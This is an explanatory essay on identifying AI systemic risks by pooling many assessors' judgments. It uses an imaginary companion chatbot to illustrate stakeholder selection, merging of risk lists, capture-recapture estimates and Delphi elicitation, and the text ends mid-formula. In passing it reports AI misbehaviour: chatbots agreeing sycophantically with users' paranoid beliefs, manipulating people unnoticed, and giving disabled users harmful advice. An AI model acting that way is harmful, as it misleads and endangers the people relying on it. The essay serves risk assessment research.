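# Identifying Systemic Risks from AI by Pooling the Judgments of Many Assessors

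## What it means to identify a systemic risk by pooling judgments

Pooled risk identification means asking many assessors what harm an AI system could do and comparing their answers. An assessor is a person, an organisation or, recently, a language model that submits or rates risks independently of the others. Whoever runs the procedure merges the submissions into one list, combines the estimates by a stated rule and treats agreement as evidence that a risk deserves action. Researchers, companies and regulators use it mainly for harms that have no historical record.

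A companion chatbot makes a convenient example. It is an app in which the user carries on a personal conversation, often over months, with a simulated friend or partner. Suppose that ten million people use one such app regularly, and that its maker wants to know before the next release what it could do to them and to the people around them. (The app is imaginary, and so are its figures.)

### Why failure statistics are missing

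Risk assessment normally starts from counts. Engineers who assess a power network draw a diagram of its generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each part fails, and combine the rates. If each of two breakers fails once in 100 demands, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands (0.01 × 0.01). *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes how this kind of analysis gained prominence in the Apollo space programme and spread to nuclear power and chemical manufacturing. Nuclear engineers use it to estimate the probability of the sequences of events that end in damage to a reactor core. Such damage is too rare to count, so they start from failures of parts such as pumps and valves, which are common enough to count.

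Neither count is available for the chatbot. Nobody can divide a language model into parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that its decision rules are opaque because they developed through training instead of being designed. These rules can also change with every new release or round of fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). The maker could count last year's complaints, but those concern last year's model. Testing before release helps only in part, since some behaviour appears only in use. For example, a week-long test cannot show how two years of daily conversation with the chatbot affect a user's marriage.

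Waiting for the statistics is also risky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Some harms from AI already have documented cases, while others remain uncertain and could be severe.

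Assessors fill the gap with judgment, reasoning from what they know of similar products, the people who use them and how the model behaves in tests. Wisakanto and colleagues propose that they answer in coarse bands, such as "between one user in 1,000 and one in 100 each year", and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each answer. That is a sensible precaution against false precision. However, the method's record in nuclear power is weaker support for using it on AI than one might think, because a reactor engineer's estimate is based on counted failures of real parts, while an assessor who picks a band for the chatbot has no comparable data.

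### Risk, hazard and the steps of an assessment

The European Union's AI Act defines risk more narrowly than everyday speech does, as the probability that a harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page). In safety engineering, a hazard is usually a source from which harm could come. The Act does not define hazard. The nearest equivalent is "systemic risk source", a term from *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. It means a factor that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or together with other factors.

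A chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever its user says is a hazard. If a user with paranoid beliefs becomes surer of them as a result, that is a harm. The risk combines how likely that harm is with how bad it would be.

The Act's definition doesn't specify how to combine the two quantities. One common way is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. If a leak of private conversations has a 10 per cent chance of occurring in a year and would hurt 100,000 users, its expected harm is 10,000 users a year. A fault that is certain to hurt 10,000 users each year has the same expected harm. A company might still reasonably treat the two differently, for instance because it could survive the fault but not the leak.

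These definitions give rise to three tasks that require different knowledge. Risk identification is finding out which harms are possible, before considering their likelihood or severity. Estimation assigns a probability and a severity to each harm on the list. Prioritisation ranks the risks by how much attention they should get, which depends on more than expected harm. Samwald and colleagues, for example, highlight harms that develop faster than countermeasures, set off further harms, or are difficult or impossible to reverse. Errors in identification are the hardest to repair, because nobody estimates or prioritises a risk that is not on the list.

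### Three senses of "systemic risk"

Assessors may understand "systemic" risk in different ways. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, trace the term to finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. The danger comes from the links between institutions. When a bank cannot repay its loans, some of its lenders can fail too, and frightened depositors can withdraw their money from sound banks.

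Darius and colleagues at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute in Berlin, extend the idea to any combination of people and technology. In this wider sense, a risk is systemic if an event would significantly impair the whole system or a large part of it, or could seriously damage social values, assets or goods. The harm can be sudden, as when a mistake in an AI-run electricity grid causes a widespread blackout, or slow, as when ranking algorithms and the people who react to them polarise opinion over years. Their study concentrates on harms that arise when several AI agents interact and that nobody could deduce from one agent alone. They also stress that such risks depend on the domain. An attack that brings down a power network, for example, would have a different effect on a gas network, because there would still be gas in the pipes. Assessors therefore need to understand the system around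 the AI as well as the AI itself. The definition is loose, since nearly any large harm to something society values would satisfy it. This is not a serious problem when searching for risks, though it would be in a statute.

The legal definition, in Article 3(65) of the AI Act, is much narrower. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The impact must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the companies that build products on it and then to their customers. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter regard the link to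 the most advanced capabilities as the core of the definition. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties under the chapter.

Read literally, this definition may cover a risk while only the best models pose it and exclude it once cheap models pose it too, although by then the danger to the public has probably grown. Such a narrow reading also fits poorly with the Act's explanatory text. The examples in the European Commission's *Recital 110* page include discrimination, disinformation and a chain reaction that affects an entire city or community, all of which would fit the wider social sense.

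A harm can be systemic in one sense but not in others, as the companion chatbot shows. Suppose it runs on a small, old model, and each of its ten million users gradually sees a little less of their friends. Sports clubs lose members, and people who have never opened the app find that fewer friends have time for them. This is a systemic harm in the wider social sense, but not in the financial sense, because no institution fails and causes another to fail. It probably falls outside the legal sense too, since a harm that an old model can cause is hardly specific to the most advanced models.

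The legal case becomes much stronger if the app runs on one of the most advanced models and the harm depends on that model's unusual skill at persuasion. Samwald and colleagues list public mental health among the matters to examine, and they treat harmful manipulation of large populations as a risk that companies must always assess. But the duties in their Code apply to the company that provides the model, which might not be the company that sells the app.

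Below, "systemic risk" without further qualification means a risk of harm that spreads across a market, a sector or a society.

### Experts and affected people

A loss of friendships happens in people's homes, where few specialists would see it, so the choice of whom to ask matters. A stakeholder is anyone, expert or not, who builds, uses, regulates or is affected by an AI system. The stakeholders affected by the chatbot include its users and also the husband who eats alone while his wife talks to it.

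Experts know how harms happen and how one case compares with others. A psychiatrist who has treated several hundred patients can say whether the app's tendency to agree with users would be dangerous to someone with delusions, and how common such delusions are. An engineer can say whether a filter would catch the dangerous conversations. Affected people know what the product does in their own lives. A user may notice that she has begun to cancel dinners to keep talking to the app, which no laboratory test would have looked for.

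The user sees one case (or a few), so she can hardly judge how common the problem is or whether she would have cancelled the dinners anyway. The expert can judge both, but only for harms that somebody has thought to look for. Affected people should not be the only ones to name risks, because they can miss some harms themselves. Manipulation is the clearest example. Samwald and colleagues include in it influence that people do not notice or cannot reasonably detect, and an outsider with access to many conversations is better placed to find such influence than its victims are.

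Samwald and colleagues' list of ways to gather information has one entry for expert interviews and panels and another for lay interviews, surveys and community consultations, which expressly mentions vulnerable groups. These entries are only examples, so a company can follow the list and still consult only experts.

### From choosing assessors to acting on the result

The phrase "algorithmic risk assessment" has two meanings. It can mean assessing the risks of an algorithm, as when an auditor examines the companion chatbot by whatever method seems suitable. It can also mean assessing risks by a fixed, repeatable procedure, as when a bank scores loan applicants with a formula, whether or not it uses any AI. Pooled risk identification is algorithmic in the second sense, because it applies a fixed procedure, in this case to an AI system. The workbook that Wisakanto and colleagues built is a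 related tool. Assessors enter their estimates, and the software compiles them into a report card. Such a tool makes the processing of the estimates repeatable, but another group of assessors might still enter different ones.

The organiser first chooses the assessors. For the chatbot, these might include psychiatrists, engineers, privacy lawyers, current and former users, and users' relatives. Real exercises vary widely in how they divide the work. Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU's Code, with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). A large panel is not necessarily a broad one, and 200 engineers could still miss the cancelled dinners.

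Each assessor then lists possible harms before seeing anyone else's list. A useful entry names the hazard, the people who would suffer and how the hazard would harm them. For example, the chatbot is available at any hour, for as long as the user wants, so the user turns to it first and lets other friendships lapse. A harm that only one assessor mentions stays on the list for now because, although that assessor may be mistaken, they may also be the only one in a position to know about it.

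The organiser then merges entries, because different people describe the same thing in different words. Entries such as "emotional dependence", "withdrawal from friends" and "loneliness" could be three separate harms or three stages of one. Keeping them all separate splits the assessors' support among near-duplicates, while grouping them all under "mental health" loses the detail the maker needs to know what to change.

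The assessors now estimate the probability and severity of each merged risk, and the organiser combines their answers. Suppose five assessors estimate the probability that, within five years, the app will have caused one in ten regular users to lose most contact with friends. They answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 60 per cent. The median is 5 per cent and the mean is 15.6 per cent. Because the choice of rule can change the result this much, the organiser should make it before seeing the answers. Some organisers use the Delphi method, in which assessors answer anonymously in rounds and may revise their estimates after reading a summary of everyone's answers and reasons.

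The panel's average does not show whether its members agree. The organiser might announce in advance that consensus requires 75 per cent of assessors to put the severity of a risk in the same band. If 32 of 40 assessors (80 per cent) choose "serious", the panel has reached consensus on severity, although it may still be divided on probability. An organiser who sets the threshold after seeing the answers can nearly always find one that the panel has met. Even when the threshold was set in advance, 80 per cent agreement is weaker evidence if most of the 32 formed their opinion from the same newspaper article.

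Finally, somebody has to act on the judgment. The chatbot's maker could limit the length of conversations, postpone the release or start to measure how often users see their friends. Companies that follow the EU's Code commit to going ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, though it has to define its criteria beforehand. Acting also makes the original judgment harder to check. If the maker limits conversations and friendships hold up, the limit may have worked, or the assessors may have been wrong. The maker could tell which by first introducing the limit for a random half of its users, and this would also start to provide the missing statistics.

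## Collecting risks from many assessors and merging them into one list

A list of risks can contain only what some assessor could notice and was willing to write down. The maker of the companion chatbot therefore has to decide whom to ask, and how, before anyone estimates a probability. Merging the answers also takes judgment, because how the organiser groups entries can determine which risks appear to have wide support.

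### Finding the assessors

Organisers usually begin with a stakeholder map, a list of a system's stakeholders by role. For a companion chatbot, *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) starts from five roles: developers, designers, decision-makers, end users and regulators. A longer version, which follows guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds clinicians, procurement staff, journalists and many others. Whoever draws the map lists the people they already have in mind, and neither version mentions the users' families.

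Snowball referral partly corrects this. The organiser asks each assessor who else the system affects or who can influence it, asks the people named the same question, removes repeated roles, and stops when a round adds nobody new. A psychiatrist might name a school counsellor, who names the parents of teenage users. When Zhou and colleagues ran this procedure with language models playing the stakeholders, one of the roles named was a parent. Human assessors refer people they know, though, so the process is unlikely to reach someone whom none of the first contacts knows.

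An open call can recruit assessors whom the organisers don't already know. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran with NIST in autumn 2024. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join, and 457 people enrolled. They did red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, for example by getting a meal planner to give harmful advice about food. The organisers then chose from the 30 highest scorers for a follow-up at a security conference. Selecting by score is a good way to find people who can break a model, but a poor way to find people harmed by ordinary use, which takes no special skill. Another exercise, with a Singapore government agency, looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages, where a team of English speakers would hardly have known what to look for.

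### What each source can supply

Expert workshops are good for working out how a harm would come about. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran 15 workshops with 82 participants, mostly about a companion chatbot. They told teams to describe each risk in enough detail for another developer to act on it. "Mental health" was too vague, but a sycophantic relationship with the companion was specific enough. Eight of these workshops, with 45 practitioners, produced the 244 distinct risks that Zhou and colleagues later used. But all the participants had university degrees and their average age was 31, so they would probably know little about what happens when an 80-year-old widower starts a relationship with the chatbot.

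Impact assessment covers benefits and countermeasures as well as risks. It is participatory when the people affected help decide what counts as a harm, but official templates do not guarantee this. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) covers 16 assessment frameworks collected in November 2022 from governments, companies and other organisations. Six of them did not specify the stakeholders, though some of the frameworks may have changed since.

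Incident databases hold cases that have already happened. The OECD's monitor contains over 17,000 incidents and hazards, which language models gather from the news (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, *Move Fast and Mend Things*, 2026). Such databases are the best check on whether a feared harm is real. However, newspapers report events, so databases built from news miss gradual harms, such as a user seeing her friends a little less each month.

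Outsiders can also report flaws directly to a company. In 2021, for instance, Twitter held a contest in which users looked for biases in its image-cropping algorithm. A complaint without details gives the developer little to work with. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a form on which reporters describe what they observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the output would look like if the company had fixed the problem. They included the last item mainly because the answer often clarifies what the reporter objected to.

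Some people describe harms without being asked. Rowe and colleagues used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and it picked out 575,000 as being about harms from AI. When they checked a sample, about 30 per cent of the selected posts were not about such harms, so the true number is probably nearer 400,000. One harm they found, which is directly relevant to the companion chatbot, was users' grief when a company discontinued their companion or changed its personality. An organiser who asks only about harms that occur while people use the app would miss harms that begin when they lose access to it.

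Rowe and colleagues' list also has gaps. It has no category for concentration of power, a standard entry in expert lists. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and they write mostly about their own lives.

### What users and affected people have found

Deng and colleagues asked 45 students at an American university to audit Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions. After a ten-minute introduction, each student searched alone for 40 minutes. The students then held a group discussion and could continue on an online forum for three weeks. They submitted 164 reports, 74 per cent of which compared the results of different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the images of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those of "Indian people", which were of clearly better quality. The fault could be found only by comparing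 images, which the student, who came from Pakistan, had a reason to do.

Ten people who evaluate generative AI for a living reviewed the reports and found them useful. But the study did not give professional auditors the same task and the same 40 minutes, so it doesn't show how many of the faults a company's own team would have missed.

In *DisaBench*, a Microsoft study, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) held five one-hour online workshops with more than 100 people with disabilities. Red-teamers and people with disabilities also tested several models by hand. The workshops and tests revealed harms for which general safety tests had no usable category, such as answers that pity the user, answers that feed a harmful habit of thought and answers that become worse once the user mentions a disability. In one case, a model told a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. Another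 model response gave a user with agoraphobia a full list of what could go wrong outside, which the user had asked for. Neither answer contains anything abusive, so a filter for toxic language lets both through. People with disabilities could veto any proposed category that they did not recognise as a real harm, and twelve categories remained.

Kim and colleagues then put 175 prompts to three models and had two annotators judge each of the 525 answers. All the annotators had relevant experience of disability, yet the pairs disagreed on 143 answers (27 per cent), which a further rater settled. These disagreements suggest that one person should not be asked to speak for a whole group. In the end, 23.6 per cent of the answers were judged harmful. Even among ordinary questions that did not try to provoke the model, about one in seven produced a harmful answer.

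The study has two weaknesses as evidence for participation. Its workshop participants came through a network for employees with disabilities, so they presumably included few people whose disability keeps them out of work. The study also didn't record who contributed what. Participants recognised many of the red-teamers' findings and added others, but the number of harms identified only in the workshops is unknown.

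*Queering the Audits* (2026) describes a quicker format for finding harms to queer communities. Four groups each received a scenario, listened to a presentation on a ready-made classification of harms, and spent 30 minutes sorting the harms they recognised into it. They then compared results in a facilitated discussion. This saves the organiser work because participants categorise the harms themselves. But they see other people's categories before describing any harms in their own words, which makes it harder to raise a harm that fits none of them.

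Companion chatbots are also hard to audit because they adapt to each user. An auditor with a new account is in effect talking to a different product from the one a user has known for two years. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits can miss harms that arise from the way people interact with personalised tools. Auditors could examine long-standing users' accounts, but those users would then have to show strangers some of their most private conversations.

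### Listing risks alone before discussing them

Deng and colleagues had their students search alone before they talked. Many groups talk first, on the theory that one person's idea sparks another's. Psychologists have tested this theory since the 1950s, usually by comparing a group that talks with a "nominal group" of the same size, whose members work alone. The experimenter pools the nominal group's ideas and counts duplicates once. Nominal groups generally produce more ideas than groups that talk.

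In 1987 the psychologists Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe studied why people produce fewer ideas when they talk in a group than when they work alone. Group members might leave the work to others, fear what the others will think, or lose ideas while they wait for a turn. Diehl and Stroebe found that waiting, which they called production blocking, caused most of the loss. In one experiment, people sat in separate rooms and a signal told them to stay silent while another member spoke. Their output fell sharply, even when they could not hear what the others said. A 1991 meta-analysis by Brian Mullen, Craig Johnson and Eduardo Salas confirmed the loss in talking groups and found that it grew with group size. Later experimenters reduced blocking by letting everyone type at once.

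These experiments counted ideas on general topics, and it is an extrapolation to apply them to risks from AI. I would expect

 fear of judgment to matter more here, since a user may not want to tell a room of engineers that she prefers the app to her husband.

Govers and colleagues kept their groups to between four and seven people, partly to limit blocking, and compared open discussion with more structured methods. In one of these, the Futures Wheel, a team writes the AI product in the middle of a sheet and asks what would happen next, then what would follow from that, through three rings of consequences. The structured methods did better than a blank canvas. However, teams using the Futures Wheel record an impact only if everyone agrees that it is plausible, so a harm that one person has seen and the others find far-fetched is left out.

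Having assessors list risks alone also keeps their entries independent. If one assessor mentions privacy and four others then write it down, the organiser counts five mentions but has learned little more than the first one provided. Examples can influence assessors in the same way as other people's remarks. In Deng and colleagues' study, students who looked at more worked examples reported harms at a higher rate (correlation 0.77), but heavy users of the examples often submitted close variations on them. One student viewed a comparison of "professional" and "unprofessional" hairstyles and immediately reported on "professional" and "unprofessional" head-shots.

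Zhou and colleagues found a similar influence when they gave 11 teams of young chatbot users a list of risks to start from. Five teams received a list from AI practitioners, and six received a list generated by simulated stakeholders. The teams with the practitioners' list named no risks in the AI system safety category, while the other teams named 3.5 on average. The size of the difference is uncertain with so few teams, but organisers who provide a starter list should expect assessors to repeat some of the risks on it.

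Discussion is still useful after everyone has written their own list. Twelve of the 45 students in Deng and colleagues' study said that seeing which topics others had covered pushed them towards neglected ones. The organiser can get both benefits by collecting the private lists first and keeping a separate record of anything the discussion adds.

### From raw entries to a merged list

Suppose a user of the companion chatbot writes, "It keeps people up talking all night, so they stop seeing their friends, and who knows who reads it all." This entry contains three harms: lost sleep, lost friendships and the exposure of private conversations. The organiser splits it into three entries and attaches the original wording and the assessor's code to each. Without the split, another assessor's entry about privacy would match the whole entry and seem to support the claim about sleep.

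The next step is to find duplicates. A program can convert each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and propose the closest pairs as possible duplicates. Zhou and colleagues used this method to compare their 244 workshop risks with risks that language models had generated. The program proposed the five closest candidates for each workshop risk, which gave over 1,000 pairs. People then checked the pairs by hand and found matches for only 108 of the 244 risks (44 per cent).

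The manual check is necessary because similarly worded entries can differ in important ways. "Users lose sleep because the app sends messages at night" and "users lose sleep because the conversations upset them" describe the same harm, but switching off notifications would fix only the first. Under a strict rule, the organiser would merge two entries only if they share the same hazard, the same affected people and the same account of how the hazard harms them. The organiser can still link entries that share only the harm.

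Even the unit of counting can cause confusion. Xia and colleagues reported that the AI Incident Database, which collects reports from the public, held over 2,200 incidents in January 2023, while Rowe and colleagues put it at over 1,600 reports in 2026. The database is unlikely to have shrunk, so one figure probably counts events and the other counts the articles about them.

Nobody can check every pair of entries in a very large collection. Rowe and colleagues had a language model extract 1.6 million short concepts from their Reddit posts and merge them in batches of 200. Repeated merging left 43,000 concepts. They ranked these by the number of posts behind each and gave the 20,000 most common to the model, which arranged them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The model formed these categories without the 23,000 rarest concepts. Leaving out rare concepts is reasonable when looking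 for common complaints, but it is a serious drawback when looking for systemic risks, because a rare entry may come from the only person who could see the danger.

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built the largest merged list of AI risks, *The AI Risk Repository*, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They drew it from published documents and have kept adding to it. According to the version published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026, their search produced 17,288 articles. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that put the most promising ones first, and stopped when further reading seemed unlikely to find more suitable documents. The search and early consultations yielded 43 documents, and later recommendations brought the total to 74.

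The team extracted 1,725 entries from these documents, keeping the original wording where possible. There are fewer distinct risks than entries because some entries overlap. A document that lists "privacy risks" and, beneath it, the leaking of sensitive information supplies two entries, and another document may supply both again. The team also left out documents that were not in English or that covered only one sector, so a hazard known mainly to hospital staff, for example, could easily be missing.

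Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries by starting from an existing classification of risks from language models, which had six areas. They coded a batch of entries, changed the classification where entries did not fit, and repeated this until it was stable. The original areas did not properly cover failures of AI systems themselves, attacks on their security or reckless competition between developers. The final version has seven domains and 24 subdomains, and 1,506 of the entries (87 per cent) fit into it. Most of the rest were too vague or were not risks. A second classification records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. About 62 per cent of the entries it covers concern the period after deployment, and 13 per cent concern the period before.

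This is careful work, but one person coded each entry, with discussion where needed, and the team has not tested whether outsiders would sort the entries the same way. Sorting consistently is hard even for people who have worked on a classification together. In Rowe and colleagues' study, two of the researchers separately checked the labels on 60 Reddit posts and agreed on 72 per cent of them.

### How the width of a category changes agreement

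Suppose ten assessors each name the harm they worry about most from a companion chatbot. Four write that users see less of their friends, three that users become dependent on the app, two that it may encourage self-harm, and one that users will grieve if the company shuts it down. How much the assessors seem to agree depends on how the organiser groups these answers.

| Width of the categories | Category with the most support | Assessors |
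|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Seeing less of friends | 4 of 10 |
| Medium | Dependence and loss of friends | 7 of 10 |
| Broad | Mental health | 10 of 10 |

If consensus requires 75 per cent agreement, the panel reaches it only under the broad heading. Yet nobody has changed their mind, and the maker still doesn't know whether to limit conversations, improve the response to suicidal users or promise not to close the service.

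In the MIT database, for example, over 75 per cent of documents mention something in the domain "AI system safety, failures and limitations". Within that domain, only 7 per cent of documents cover risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3 per cent cover the welfare of AI systems. A document about unreliable software and a document about the rights of machines both count towards the 75 per cent, although they have almost nothing in common.

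Narrow categories can also hide agreement. Slattery and colleagues put each entry in the single most relevant subdomain. False news made with AI could go under misinformation or under malicious actors, so two documents that raise the same worry may end up in different subdomains. On average, a document covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains. Its authors may never have considered the risks in the other 16, or may have thought them outside their subject, so leaving a risk out shouldn't count as a vote against it.

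The organiser could reasonably count two risks together if one measure would reduce both, and should otherwise count them separately. Rowe and colleagues, for example, divide privacy risks into leaks of personal information, leaks of business secrets, training on people's data without consent, and surveillance. A company can stop training on conversations and still leak them, so this rule would separate training without consent from leaks. Publishing the support for each risk under both a broad and a narrow definition would also let readers see whether assessors still agree when the risk is defined narrowly.

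### Estimating the risks that nobody listed

If a search stops producing new risks, that is only weak evidence that the list is complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low, and that the team's composition and instructions can change what it finds.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. This is the capture-recapture method, and in principle it works for risks too, with lists of risks from two groups of assessors in place of the two catches.

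Let group A list *a* risks and group B list *b*, with *m* risks on both lists, and let *N* be the unknown total. Suppose that the groups work independently and that every risk is equally easy to find. Group B should then find the same share of A's risks as it finds of all risks:

*m* / *a* = *b* / *N*, and therefore *N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

If group A lists 20 risks, group B lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the groups have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different risks, so about 5 are missing. The method estimates only how many risks are missing, not what they are or whether any of them is serious.

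Now suppose that the members of both groups trained at the same universities and read the same reports. They think of more of the same risks, so the overlap rises from 10 to 13 and the estimated total falls to 20 × 15 / 13, or about 23. The groups have found 22, so the list looks almost complete. But the actual number of risks hasn't changed. The shared training has made both groups more likely to overlook the same risks, and the formula gives a lower total whether the overlap comes from similar training or from a thorough search.

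Independent groups can produce the same illusion if some risks are much easier to see than others. Suppose there are 60 risks. Every group lists the 10 obvious ones, but has only a one in five chance of finding each of the 50 obscure ones. Each group would then list about 20 risks, 10 obvious and 10 obscure. Two groups would share all 10 obvious risks and, by chance, about 2 obscure ones, for an overlap of 12. The formula gives 20 × 20 / 12, or about 33. Together the groups have found 28 risks, so they would conclude that about 5 are missing, when the true figure is 32. This is probably the normal situation with AI, where privacy leaks are much easier to think of than the cancelled dinners.

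The estimate can also be too high. Psychiatrists and engineers may look in such different places that their lists barely overlap, which raises the estimate. Careless merging has the same effect. In the first example, if the organiser fails to recognise 2 of the 10 matches, the overlap falls to 8 and the estimated total rises to 37.5. The merged list then appears to contain 27 risks, and the estimated number of missing risks rises from 5 to about 10.

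Software engineers have tested capture-recapture on inspections, in which several reviewers separately search the same document or code for faults. Inspections suit the method relatively well because the reviewers work from a fixed text and can usually tell whether two of them have found the same fault. *STADS* (2018) applies related methods from ecology to fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each newly discovered behaviour of the program counts as a species. A tester can use the species found so far to estimate what proportion of all species has been found and how many more inputs are needed to reach a chosen proportion. These estimates improve with more inputs, and a fuzzer can generate another million overnight, whereas a workshop organiser has perhaps eight groups.

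Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for a list of AI risks. A first attempt could use data from existing workshops on companion chatbots, if the organisers recorded which groups named each risk and not just the merged total. Because assessors' knowledge probably overlaps, the result would be best read as a rough minimum for the number of risks still missing.

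## Combining different estimates of probability and severity

Once the maker of the companion chatbot has a merged list of risks, each assessor estimates how likely and how severe each risk is. Their estimates can easily differ by a factor of ten or more. The organiser can ask the assessors to exchange reasons and revise their estimates, or can combine the estimates arithmetically. Most procedures do both, in that order.

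### The Delphi method round by round

The Delphi method comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, traces it to 1953, when he and his colleague Olaf Helmer began to question groups repeatedly and show them a summary of the answers between rounds. The method is meant to use a group's combined knowledge without the drawbacks of a meeting, where the person who talks most has too much influence, much of the talk is irrelevant and members feel pressure to conform. Assessors therefore answer anonymously, and the organiser controls what they learn about each other's views. The group's answer is a statistic such as the median, so the assessors don't have to agree.

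*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) describes the classical version. In an open first round, assessors name the issues they consider important, and the organiser merges these into a questionnaire. In the second round, they estimate quantities. The organiser then sends everyone the median and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. In the third round, assessors may revise their estimates, and those who remain outside the quartiles may have to explain why. The organiser repeats this until the answers stop changing much.

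In the earlier example, the assessors estimate how likely the chatbot is to cause one in ten regular users to lose most contact with their friends within five years. Suppose the five answer 1, 2, 5, 20 and 60 per cent. The quartiles are 2 and 20 per cent, so the organiser asks the two assessors outside that range for their reasons. A school counsellor answered 60 per cent because she has seen several pupils withdraw in this way. An engineer answered 1 per cent because he assumed that the maker would soon limit the length of conversations. The other three can now judge whether the counsellor's pupils are typical, and all five can agree on whether to assume a limit.

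Assessors' reasons matter more than the summary figures. In an experiment Rowe and Wright published in 1996, people who saw only the others' reasons changed their forecasts less than people who saw only averages, but their changes tended to make the forecasts more accurate. Rowe and Wright recommend collecting reasons from everyone, because two people can give the same number for different reasons. They also suggest about three rounds with 5 to 20 experts, though a later Delphi study of AI risks used 272. More rounds tend to make busy people drop out, and in one study accuracy fell after the third. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that even three rounds typically take three to four months.

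### What the IDEA protocol changes

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) grew out of requests from the Australian government for better judgments on biosecurity. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, sets out its steps. Experts first investigate the question and give a private estimate. They then see how their estimate compares with the others', discuss the differences with a facilitator's help, and make a second and final private estimate. The organiser aggregates these final estimates mathematically.

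The main change from classical Delphi is that the experts talk to each other. They clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test the reasoning, which is quicker in conversation than through written summaries, but they don't try to reach a consensus. Discussion also brings back the risk that confident speakers will sway the others, although the private final estimate limits this. Rowe and Wright reviewed comparisons between Delphi and a similar format with discussion and found mixed results.

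Experts using IDEA also give a range. For a quantity, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. An assessor of the chatbot might say that between 20 and 200 of every 1,000 regular users will lose most contact with friends, with a best guess of 60, and that she is 70 per cent confident in the range. If she gives ten such ranges, about seven should contain the truth. Experts give the extremes first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. For the probability of a single event, Hemming and colleagues leave out the confidence question, since few people can say how confident they are in their own degree of belief.

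They also advise giving experts background data only after they have made their first estimates, because people cling to figures they have seen, even irrelevant ones. If the chatbot's maker opens the workshop by saying that 3 per cent of users have complained of loneliness, many first estimates will probably be close to 3 per cent.

### How much Delphi improves accuracy

Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), counted studies that compared Delphi with other group methods. Delphi did better than a simple average of separate estimates in twelve studies and worse in two, with two ties. It did better than ordinary group discussion in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. The review found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured procedures.

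These counts make the evidence look stronger than it is. Only five of the twelve favourable studies reported a significant gain in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those may have analysed the same data. In the other seven, the advantage was partial or depended on conditions. One study found that accuracy improved on questions about when an event would happen but not on whether it would happen, which is usually the question in a risk assessment. In another, panels improved on questions within their field and got worse on questions outside it.

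The experiments also differ from the assessment of AI risks. Dalkey and his colleagues, for instance, asked students questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. In one experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions and then saw a summary of the group's answers. The median became more accurate on eight questions, less accurate on four and stayed the same on eight. When the participants then discussed the questions in small groups, the median improved on nine and worsened on eight. Across all the experiments, repeated rounds brought answers much closer together but made the group's answer only slightly more accurate.

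Later experiments have given similar results. In 2011 Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong compared four group methods, using 227 participants and ten factual questions. They found no significant overall difference between Delphi and face-to-face meetings, though Delphi was more accurate than a simple average. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, report that pooled estimates almost always did better than individual ones and that the Delphi step improved them further. It is therefore reasonable to expect discussion and revision to improve estimates modestly when the assessors know something about the question. Nobody has shown such a gain for unprecedented harms, because there are no outcomes to check the answers against.

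### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

After the last round the organiser still has several numbers and usually needs one. For *n* probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the mean is

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

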